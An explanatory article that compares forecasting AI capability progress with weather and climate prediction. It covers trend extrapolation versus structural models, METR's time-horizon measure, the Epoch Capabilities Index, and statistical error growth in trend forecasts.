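# Trend extrapolation and structural models in forecasting AI progress, compared with weather and climate prediction

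## What the comparison with weather and climate means

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or of when they will first reach a given level of ability. Governments and companies rely on these forecasts to decide how fast to write rules or build data centres. There are two main ways to make them.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, without modelling what causes it. A parent does this when they mark a child's height on a door frame every birthday, find the marks about six centimetres apart, and pencil in next year's mark at the same spacing. The guess will probably be right to within a centimetre or two. But if the parent extends the same line from 110 centimetres at age five, it predicts a height of 2.6 metres at thirty. The marks alone give no reason to stop the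 line sooner, so the parent also has to know something about how children grow.

A structural model forecasts progress using equations for its causes and how they affect each other. The same method works for a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Someone who measures the flow from the tap and works out how fast water drains at each depth can calculate the depth ten minutes from now. She can also calculate what happens if somebody turns the tap down, which she could not do from old water marks on the side of the bath. But she can also make more mistakes, such as getting the drainage rate wrong, that would make her forecast wrong.

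Meteorologists have long experience with both trend extrapolation and structural models. The comparison with their work only partly supports using trend lines for the near future of AI and structural models for the far future. That division seems to follow from the fact that weather forecasts are good for days while climate projections run for decades. However, equating trend lines with weather forecasts is an important mistake, and AI forecasters lack several things that climate scientists rely on.

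### What AI forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores cannot rise past 100%, so any one benchmark eventually stops showing progress. Two other measures can track progress for longer. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale.

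Those are measures of what AI can do, whereas training compute and effective compute measure what goes into building it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much training compute, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises eightfold.

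With these in hand a trend forecast takes one line. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the doubling time *d* is the time it takes to double, and the forecast for a date *t* years ahead is

future value = present value × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In a hypothetical example, a time horizon of four hours that doubles every six months would reach 16 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The calculation does not include money, chips, researchers or algorithms as inputs.

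### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident that tiny errors in a weather simulation's starting values can grow very large, as Emanuel (2011) recounts in the biographical memoir *Edward Norton Lorenz*. In 1961 Lorenz was running a simplified model of the atmosphere, made up of twelve equations, on an early desktop computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To look more closely at one stretch of the simulation, he typed in twelve numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. About an hour later, the new run was no more like the old one than any two states picked at random. The difference came from an error of less than one part in a thousand, because the printout gave three decimal places and the computer worked with six.

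In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, Lorenz (1965) then deliberately started runs of a larger model from slightly different states and compared them. Initial errors as large as those in real weather observations took from a few days to a few weeks to ruin the forecast, depending on the circulation pattern.

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) concludes that day-to-day weather forecasts have an absolute limit of a few weeks, even with better instruments. Studies with large models had generally found that small errors double every two to four days. Errors at scales too small for a model to resolve reach their full size within a fraction of a day and spread to larger scales. After a day or so, they cause temperature errors of about one degree at those larger scales, however good the original observations. These errors then double every three days, reaching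 four degrees by day seven. They would reach sixteen degrees by day thirteen, but growth slows as the error approaches that of a random guess.

Two weeks is the usual round figure for the limit of medium-range weather forecasting, and *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a review by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (October 2026), uses it too. The review also cites studies in which AI models kept some predictability for longer once researchers optimised the starting state.

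Chaos of this sort limits forecasts of only some systems. Lorenz noted that forecasters can predict ocean tides about as accurately several years ahead as several days ahead, because tides are essentially periodic and the weather largely is not.

### Why climate projections can run for decades

We can predict that Oslo will be warmer in July next year than in January, because the sun will be higher, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on 14 July. Climate projections use the same kind of reasoning. Climate is the statistics of the weather over a long span (averages, ranges, the frequency of extremes), and those statistics depend on conditions that last longer than any one storm. One such condition is forcing, an outside influence that drives a system, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Another is feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause. For example,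 warming melts ice, the darker ground underneath absorbs more sunlight, and the warming increases. Feedback can also slow a change. When a bath fills with its drain open, the tap is a forcing and the drain is a feedback, because deeper water drains faster, which slows the rise.

Averaging weather into climate does not by itself make long-range forecasts possible. Lorenz stated in 1975 that a series which never repeats does not become periodic when averaged, so climate, like weather, is not guaranteed to be predictable at unlimited range. Forecasts of next winter or next century need something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, or something the forecaster can specify in advance, such as carbon dioxide concentration. Similarly, combining forty AI benchmarks into one index smooths out the noise of each, but that smoothness is no evidence about where the index will go in ten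 years.

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction, and the distinction applies to AI better than almost any other part of the comparison. Predictions of the first kind, which could more plainly be called "dated", concern chronological order, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. Predictions of the second kind, or "conditional" predictions, concern dependence, such as how the climate would differ if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. An answer to the carbon dioxide question is not a dated prediction unless someone also predicts that the concentration will double. Many later writers use "first kind" for weather forecasts from a known starting state, but in this paper Lorenz used both terms for climate.

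Most people who ask about AI want a dated prediction, such as the year in which AI will be able to do some job. A structural model gives a conditional prediction, that AI will be able to do the job in a certain year if training compute grows at a certain rate and AI speeds up research by a certain amount. To turn this into a dated prediction, the forecaster also has to predict how fast compute will grow. Lorenz saw climate science in the same position. He wrote that people would want a prediction of the first kind but, for lack of skill, might have to settle for the second.

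He also drew the "perhaps unexpected" conclusion that a climate that is easier to predict in the dated sense is harder to predict in the conditional sense. Slow variations help a forecaster predict next year, since next year will resemble this one. They also make one year, or even one century, a poor sample of the long-run statistics, so anyone studying how those statistics depend on carbon dioxide must run the model for much longer. Something loosely similar happens with AI, where a long stretch of steady growth makes next year's score easy to guess but gives researchers very little variation from which to learn what the growth depends on.

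### Which weather forecast a trend line resembles

When Lorenz wrote in the 1960s, there were two kinds of objective procedure for forecasting weather. Empirical procedures, now usually called statistical, fit formulas to past observations. Dynamical procedures start from the physics of the atmosphere and calculate forward. A number of statistical forecasters then believed that linear regression would always do at least as well as numerical calculation, and thought a mathematical theorem supported them. According to Emanuel, Lorenz was deeply sceptical. He planned to generate artificial weather from known equations and see how well regression could reproduce it. He realised at the start that equations with repeating solutions would make the test worthless, because statistical methods reproduce a repeating pattern trivially. He searched until he found twelve equations whose solutions varied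 irregularly, and regression did a mediocre job of reproducing them. He later made his typing discovery on this same toy atmosphere.

Modern weather forecasting grew out of dynamical models, which compute the weather from physical equations. *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two simple methods it had to beat. Persistence assumes that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, and climatology assumes that the weather on a given date will match the average for that date in recent years. Until the end of the nineteenth century, no method did consistently better than both. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast that had taken him six weeks to compute by hand, and it was badly wrong. In 1950 a team under Jule Charney ran a numerical forecast on ENIAC, the only computer available to them,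 and needed 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of weather. Faster computers then made this approach standard.

An AI trend line is closer to a persistence forecast, or a small statistical forecast, than to a conventional weather forecast. A persistence forecast assumes that the weather will stay the same, and a trend line assumes that progress will be as fast next year as this year. A conventional weather forecast uses a structural model with equations for the causes, and it works over a short range because meteorologists know the equations and can measure the starting state. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Statistical forecast* lists the weaknesses of the statistical method: a short record, the danger of overfitting (mistaking noise for pattern), frequent assumptions of linearity, and often no physical considerations. All of them apply to a line through a few years of AI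 scores.

The success of weather forecasting doesn't support trend extrapolation, and if anything it favours structural models. Trend lines can still be useful, though. Persistence, which assumes that the weather won't change, remained a benchmark for so long because it is hard to beat over a day or two.

Since the early 2020s, neural networks that learn from past weather, with no equations of motion written in, have come to rival the physical models. This partly vindicates the statistical forecasters, but Beucler and colleagues stress how much these networks depend on physics. Their developers train them on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model, and usually start them from a state that a physical model helped to estimate. The networks also have many more examples to learn from. Forty years of weather in six-hour steps contains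 more than 58,000 cases of one global state followed by the next, while people forecasting AI progress have a few years of scores along a single path.

### Why a good short-range model cannot simply run for longer

These learned weather models are the best available test of whether short-range skill carries over to the long range. A typical model takes the current state of the atmosphere and computes the state about six or twelve hours later. The forecaster then feeds the output back in as the next input, and could in principle repeat this until the forecast reaches fifty years ahead.

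Beucler and colleagues cite a public benchmark, ChaosBench, on which models built for weather often did worse than plain climatology after about ten days. One reason is that developers usually tune these models to minimise error over a few days, whereas a climate model is judged on statistics over years and decades. A lower error in short-range forecasts does not guarantee a more accurate response to greenhouse gases. Also, a network that learns a single combined update for six hours may mix heating by radiation with everything else that happened in those hours, so that nobody can raise carbon dioxide without changing the other effects too.

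The AI Model Intercomparison Project, a first round of comparisons, had each learned model simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using actual sea-surface temperatures. Several reproduced the main features of those years, including the response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Some underestimated the warming trend. Despite their agreement about the past, the models' responses diverged when researchers shifted sea-surface temperatures by the same amount everywhere, a condition outside the historical record.

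Beucler and colleagues conclude from this that AI in climate modelling must meet two minimum requirements. Forcings must enter the model explicitly enough that a user can vary each one independently, and researchers must test the model under conditions unlike its training data.

A trend line of ECI scores over time fails the first requirement because the date is its only input, so it cannot show what would happen if spending on compute stopped growing. A structural model with compute as an input meets the requirement, at least in principle. The second requirement is harder for any model to meet. Beucler and colleagues acknowledge that physical climate models face it too, because no one can check them against climates that no one has observed. Their review therefore gives strong reason not to extend a short-range method to longer periods, but much less reason to trust any particular long-range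 model.

### How the sources of uncertainty change with lead time

Climate scientists divide uncertainty about the future into parts. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) splits the spread in temperature projections for the twenty-first century into three parts. The projections came from 15 global climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions.

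- **Internal variability** is the natural fluctuation of the climate when nothing outside pushes on it. It can reverse a long-term warming trend for a decade or so.
- **Model uncertainty** is the disagreement between models that receive the same forcing.
- **Scenario uncertainty** comes from not knowing future emissions.

The variances add up at each lead time *t*:

total variance(*t*) = internal + model(*t*) + scenario(*t*)

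Internal variability stays about the same size however far ahead one looks, while model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty grow. For predictions of the coming decade's average temperature, internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere, and it exceeded 70% of the total at high latitudes, where the models differ most in their feedbacks. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, but model uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes.

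Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty (at the 90% confidence level) by the expected warming. For the global average, measured from the year 2000, this ratio was lowest at a lead time of around 40 years. It is higher at shorter lead times because natural fluctuations are large compared with the small amount of warming, and at longer ones because models and scenarios diverge. A forecast for next year can therefore be more uncertain, relative to the expected warming, than one for the 2040s, contrary to what experience with weather would suggest.

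They acknowledge that their method was simple. They used the 15 models that happened to exist, and their three scenarios do not cover the range of possible human choices. They expected better estimates to change the numbers but not the overall pattern for the next few decades.

### Mapping the pieces onto AI

Each part of the climate picture has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Climate projection | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match is poor |
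|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Current benchmark scores, time horizon and ECI | Outsiders can score only the models that companies let them use |
| Internal variability | Release timing, luck in training, noise in tests | Companies choose their release dates |
| Forcing | Spending on compute | Investors respond to AI progress, so the influence is only partly an outside one |
| Feedback | AI-assisted research, which speeds up the next round of AI | Researchers disagree about its strength |
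| Model differences | Forecasters' differing equations and parameters | Few models exist, and they share many assumptions |
| Emissions scenarios | Policy and investment decisions | A decision can take effect within months |

Release timing in AI is much like natural variability in climate. The best public score may stay flat for a few months and then jump when a company releases a model, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. This effect can easily outweigh the trend over a few months but matters little over several years, just as one cold winter is weak evidence about global warming.

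Further ahead, differences between models should become the main source of uncertainty, especially differences over how much AI speeds up AI research. Two forecasters, one who assumes this feedback is small and one who assumes it is large, may make almost identical forecasts for next spring but very different ones for five years out. Climate models similarly disagree strongly about warming at high latitudes.

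The two fields probably differ most in how soon scenario uncertainty matters. Projected temperatures under the three emissions scenarios were nearly identical until around 2025, a quarter of a century after the scenarios began to diverge, because the climate responds slowly. AI has no comparable delay. A data centre takes perhaps a year or two to build, and a government can restrict chip exports or the training of large models far faster than that. A climate forecast can therefore leave out emissions policy for a couple of decades, while an AI forecast may be able to leave out policy and spending for only a year. If there is a range at which AI forecasts are best, far enough ahead for the trend to exceed the noise of releases but too near for the effects of human choices to have spread, it is likely a few years at most. This is a guess, without a calculation as careful as Hawkins and Sutton's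 to support it.

Separating uncertainty about models from uncertainty about policy also shows which kind research can reduce. More study can narrow the disagreement between climate models, but it can't predict what governments will decide about emissions. Similarly, better experiments on AI-assisted research would help forecasters agree on how much AI speeds up its own development, but wouldn't help them predict new export controls.

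### Where the comparison is weakest

The most serious gap in the comparison is that AI progress has no known conservation laws. Conservation of energy and mass limits what a climate model can do, even when it simulates a world no one has seen. But this difference can be overstated. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, by Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, points out that most physical climate models explicitly conserve only mass and, to a lesser degree, energy. Those two laws also don't usefully constrain climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so climate scientists also have a central quantity that they cannot simply derive from physics.

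Weather and climate modelers have some physical laws to work from, and AI forecasters have none of comparable standing. Effective compute equals training compute times algorithmic efficiency by definition, so that equation rules nothing out. The regularities that link compute to performance are curves fitted to data. Lorenz warned about such curves in 1975. Some climate models of the day used a fitted relation with temperature to calculate how much sunlight the Earth reflects. The standard observations used to fit it all came from a warm period between ice ages, so the relation might not hold during an ice age. Similarly, a relation between compute and capability that researchers fitted while people did nearly all the research could fail once AI does much of it.

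This is hard to check because the record is short. Even climate scientists have only one modern history to work from, and Beucler and colleagues note that the different forcings rose and fell together during it, so a model trained only on observations may learn correlations that fail when the forcings stop changing together. In AI, compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown together, over a much shorter period. Climate scientists can at least run controlled experiments in physical models and use evidence from the distant past, but AI has no distant past to study.

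Human decisions also matter more in forecasting AI progress than in forecasting the weather. In the 1960s Lorenz remarked that since people build large artificial lakes and clear vast forests, anyone who claims that the atmosphere is deterministic must claim the same of human behaviour. He could set this point aside because human behaviour was only a minor cause of failed weather forecasts. But AI progress depends almost entirely on what people choose to fund, build and permit, with a growing contribution from the AI systems themselves.

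AI progress is also harder to measure than weather or climate. A thermometer reading of 15 degrees means the same thing in 1950 and 2050, and meteorologists don't argue about whether to measure temperature, as AI researchers do about benchmarks. Tidy, automatically scored tasks may exaggerate how useful a model is in an untidy workplace. It's also unclear whether going from a one-hour to a two-hour time horizon is as much progress as going from one month to two, or whether a point of ECI is worth as much near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Two forecasters can therefore agree on next year's score and still disagree about what that model will be able to do in an office.

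## The case for extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters who extend trend lines know that the method has no theory of progress behind it, and many consider this an advantage. The one main assumption is that the pace will hold, so there are few guesses to get wrong, and anyone with a calculator can check the result.

A structural model needs a number for every cause it includes, and some of those numbers rest on very little evidence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built such a model to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, one of the METR paper's main authors pointed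 out that there is little data on this parameter. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The AI Futures Project also relies on the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Supporters also argue that a measured trend already includes the effects of causes that nobody can model separately. AI improves because companies buy more chips, find better training methods, collect better data and hire more people. Outsiders can measure few of these well, but a benchmark score reflects their combined effect. In the same way, a household can guess next winter's electricity bill from the last few winters' bills without knowing how much each appliance uses. Adding up the use of every appliance would take longer and might well be less accurate,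 though it could work better if the household had just bought an electric car.

There is some evidence for this from older technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, is that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law instead ties the cost to a cause, the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two laws and finds Wright's only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is weaker evidence against structural models than it seems, because the two laws give nearly the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate, and knowing the cause helps only when that rate changes.

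Trend forecasts of AI progress also get quick feedback. Someone who projects the climate of 2060 has to wait decades to find out how good the projection was. METR added new models to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on seven dates between December 2025 and May 2026, so a forecast for the following year can be checked several times before the year ends. However, the feedback is getting expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

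### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

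Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

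Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes this decline by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

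The fit finds two numbers for each model. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. The second, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. An AI with a two-hour time horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve has to be symmetrical in this way, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one.

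The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

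In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to find the trend. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

### Why the slope is firmer than any single score

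GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. That is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years, or roughly one every six months. If METR's estimate for GPT-2 were off by a factor of two, this doubling time would change by little more than two weeks. Errors also tend to affect all the models together. For example, a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's time horizon and leaves the doubling time about the same.

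ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

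*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that, among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models seem to leap ahead as they cross the easier range, so a line fitted through that period may overstate how fast AI was improving. The best models had passed this range by early 2025, so the finding casts more doubt on doubling times fitted to the years before then than on growth measured since.

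### The doubling times METR has reported

METR has revised its estimate as new models appeared and as it added longer tasks.

| Date of estimate | Tasks | Period of the trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, with a later revision | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months (207 days in the revision, 95% interval 166–240) |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | From 2023 | About 4.3 months (131 days) |
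| November 2026 | New suite with harder tasks | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days for the 50% time horizon and 213 days for the 80% time horizon. From these figures it derives a rule of thumb that whatever AI can do half the time today, it should be able to do 80% of the time about two doublings later. Two doublings took 14 months at the original pace and would take about seven months at the latest pace.

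METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 because the first figure averages over six years and the later ones cover only recent, faster years. The drop does not mean that the first estimate was wrong by half. The original paper already contained early signs of the faster pace, since Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024, and o3 lay well above the long-run line. A LessWrong post on the January 2026 update, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, put the pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, against threefold a year before 2024.

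Trend extrapolation involves a judgement about where to start the line. Two forecasters can use the same data and method and get rates that differ by a factor of nearly two if one starts in 2019 and the other in 2024. More data doesn't settle where to start, because that depends on whether the recent pace will last, which depends on what caused it.

METR's confidence interval shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on which tasks METR happened to choose. It doesn't account for the chance that the rate of progress will change. METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the data. It resamples groups of tasks, tasks within the groups and runs of each task.

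Error bars on individual models grew very wide over the same period. METR's note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals were wide because there were too few hard tasks, and a test can't measure a model precisely when the model passes nearly everything on it. Most tasks behind the original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In mid-2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

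METR extended the range of its measurements with a new suite of harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

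The time horizon covers one family of tasks, while the ECI draws on many benchmarks of very different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to put them on one scale. Their model gives each AI a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose that *α* is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark, and that one AI scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 4 units apart. A later AI that scores 50% on the hard benchmark must be 2 units more capable than the first, even if it was never tested on the easy one. Because some models were tested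 on both benchmarks, an old model tested only on the easy one can be placed on the same scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores. Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the predicted scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The published ECI rescales these values to more convenient numbers.

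The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was nearly linear, and the researchers didn't build this in, because their method uses no information about release dates or compute. Capability on this scale also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (*R*² = 0.85), and a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. Two different ways of measuring progress gave similar rates, which is one of the better reasons to think that the trend isn't just a quirk of METR's tasks.

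The published index has been rising faster than it used to. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at that rate. Extending that rate from 174 gives about 188 for November 2027.

It is much harder to say what a model with an ECI of 188 could do. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

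### From 27 hours to a working month

Time horizons at least have a unit that people understand. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. The time needed to reach any target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / present value)

Going from 27 hours to 167 is a factor of 6.2, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about nine months, until around the beginning of September 2027. If the pace drops back to seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until about June 2028.

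| Doubling time | To a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 4.3 months | 11 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |

An error in the starting value matters less than an error in the rate. If the true time horizon in November 2026 was half of what METR measured, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months at the fast rate. The difference between a time horizon of 20 hours and one of 30 changes the forecast by a couple of months at most. Choosing the slow rate over the fast one adds about nine months to the forecast for a working-month time horizon and 21 months for a working-year one.

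The working-year column also extends the measure beyond what METR is willing to defend. In a January 2026 note, METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

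### How fast the error should grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this sort of forecast on other technologies, using the cost histories of 53 of them, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and milk. Starting from each year in the past, they extended the trend from the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened. They checked more than 8,000 forecasts this way.

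Farmer and Lafond model progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the forecast for every later year. METR's straight-line fit treats an AI model's position above the line as a temporary deviation, so its forecasts start from the line. Random-walk forecasts start from the latest measurement, as the calculation from 27 hours did. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast costs more accurately on average than a straight-line fit, especially over short periods.

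The model gives the size of the error in terms of *σ*², the variance of one year's shock; *τ*, the number of years ahead; and *m*, the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

Over *τ* years the forecaster misses *τ* new shocks, and their variances add up to *σ*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also a little off, because it is an average of *m* noisy changes, and such an average has variance *σ*²/*m*. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after *τ* years the mistake is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large. Added together,

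error variance = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*. When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, more of its expected error therefore comes from not knowing the true rate than from unexpected changes in the future.

Suppose, for illustration, that one year's shock to AI time horizons has a standard deviation of one doubling. The typical error, in doublings, would be:

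| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yearly changes | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 7 yearly changes | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 30 yearly changes | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A one-year forecast is almost as accurate with three years of data as with thirty. It is good to within a factor of about 2.2 with three years of data and about two with thirty. For a five-year forecast, the typical error is a factor of 13 with three years of data and a factor of five with thirty. This is the best statistical argument for using trend lines to forecast a year or so ahead and for distrusting them five years ahead.

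Measuring more often doesn't fix the problem. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the total change between the first and last measurements divided by the total time, because the measurements in between cancel out. Testing a hundred models over three years therefore gives no better estimate of the long-run rate than testing only the first and last of them. The extra measurements do help in estimating the size of the shocks. When forecasters must estimate that size from the same record, Farmer and Lafond multiply the formula by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes. This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for thirty. For three changes it divides by zero, so three are too few to estimate both a trend and its error bars in this way.

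The shocks may well be larger than the guess of one doubling a year. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster had larger shocks. The standard deviation of the shocks was about 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement, plus a small constant. At a 3.6-month doubling time, this would imply shocks of about two and a half doublings a year. That figure is weak evidence, because even the fastest of the technologies, DNA sequencing, improved far more slowly than AI time horizons have. But the change from seven months per doubling to 3.6 is a difference of about 1.6 doublings a year. Shocks in the cost data also tended to carry over from one year to the next, which makes forecast errors larger than the simple formula gives.

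Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies favored trend extrapolation in one way. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Trends broke in some of the remaining histories, but the forecasts held up well enough for them to conclude that such breaks are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. As an example, they used the method to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

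### Whether the trend covers more than tidy software tasks

The most common objection to METR's trend is that its tasks are unlike most work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations or an old codebase, and have answers that a computer can score. METR agrees with much of this. When its researchers tried tasks from their own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a new hire two hours, which an experienced colleague might finish in 15 minutes.

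The gaps between kinds of work are larger still. According to METR's note, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Developers can also train models on any task that can be scored automatically, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overstating what models can do elsewhere.

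If AI is worse at messy work by a constant factor, the trend still holds for messy work, but with a delay. A time horizon 40 times shorter is 5.3 doublings behind, which is 19 months at the fast rate and a little over three years at the slow one. A slower rate of improvement on messy work would be a more serious problem for the forecast, because the delay would then keep growing.

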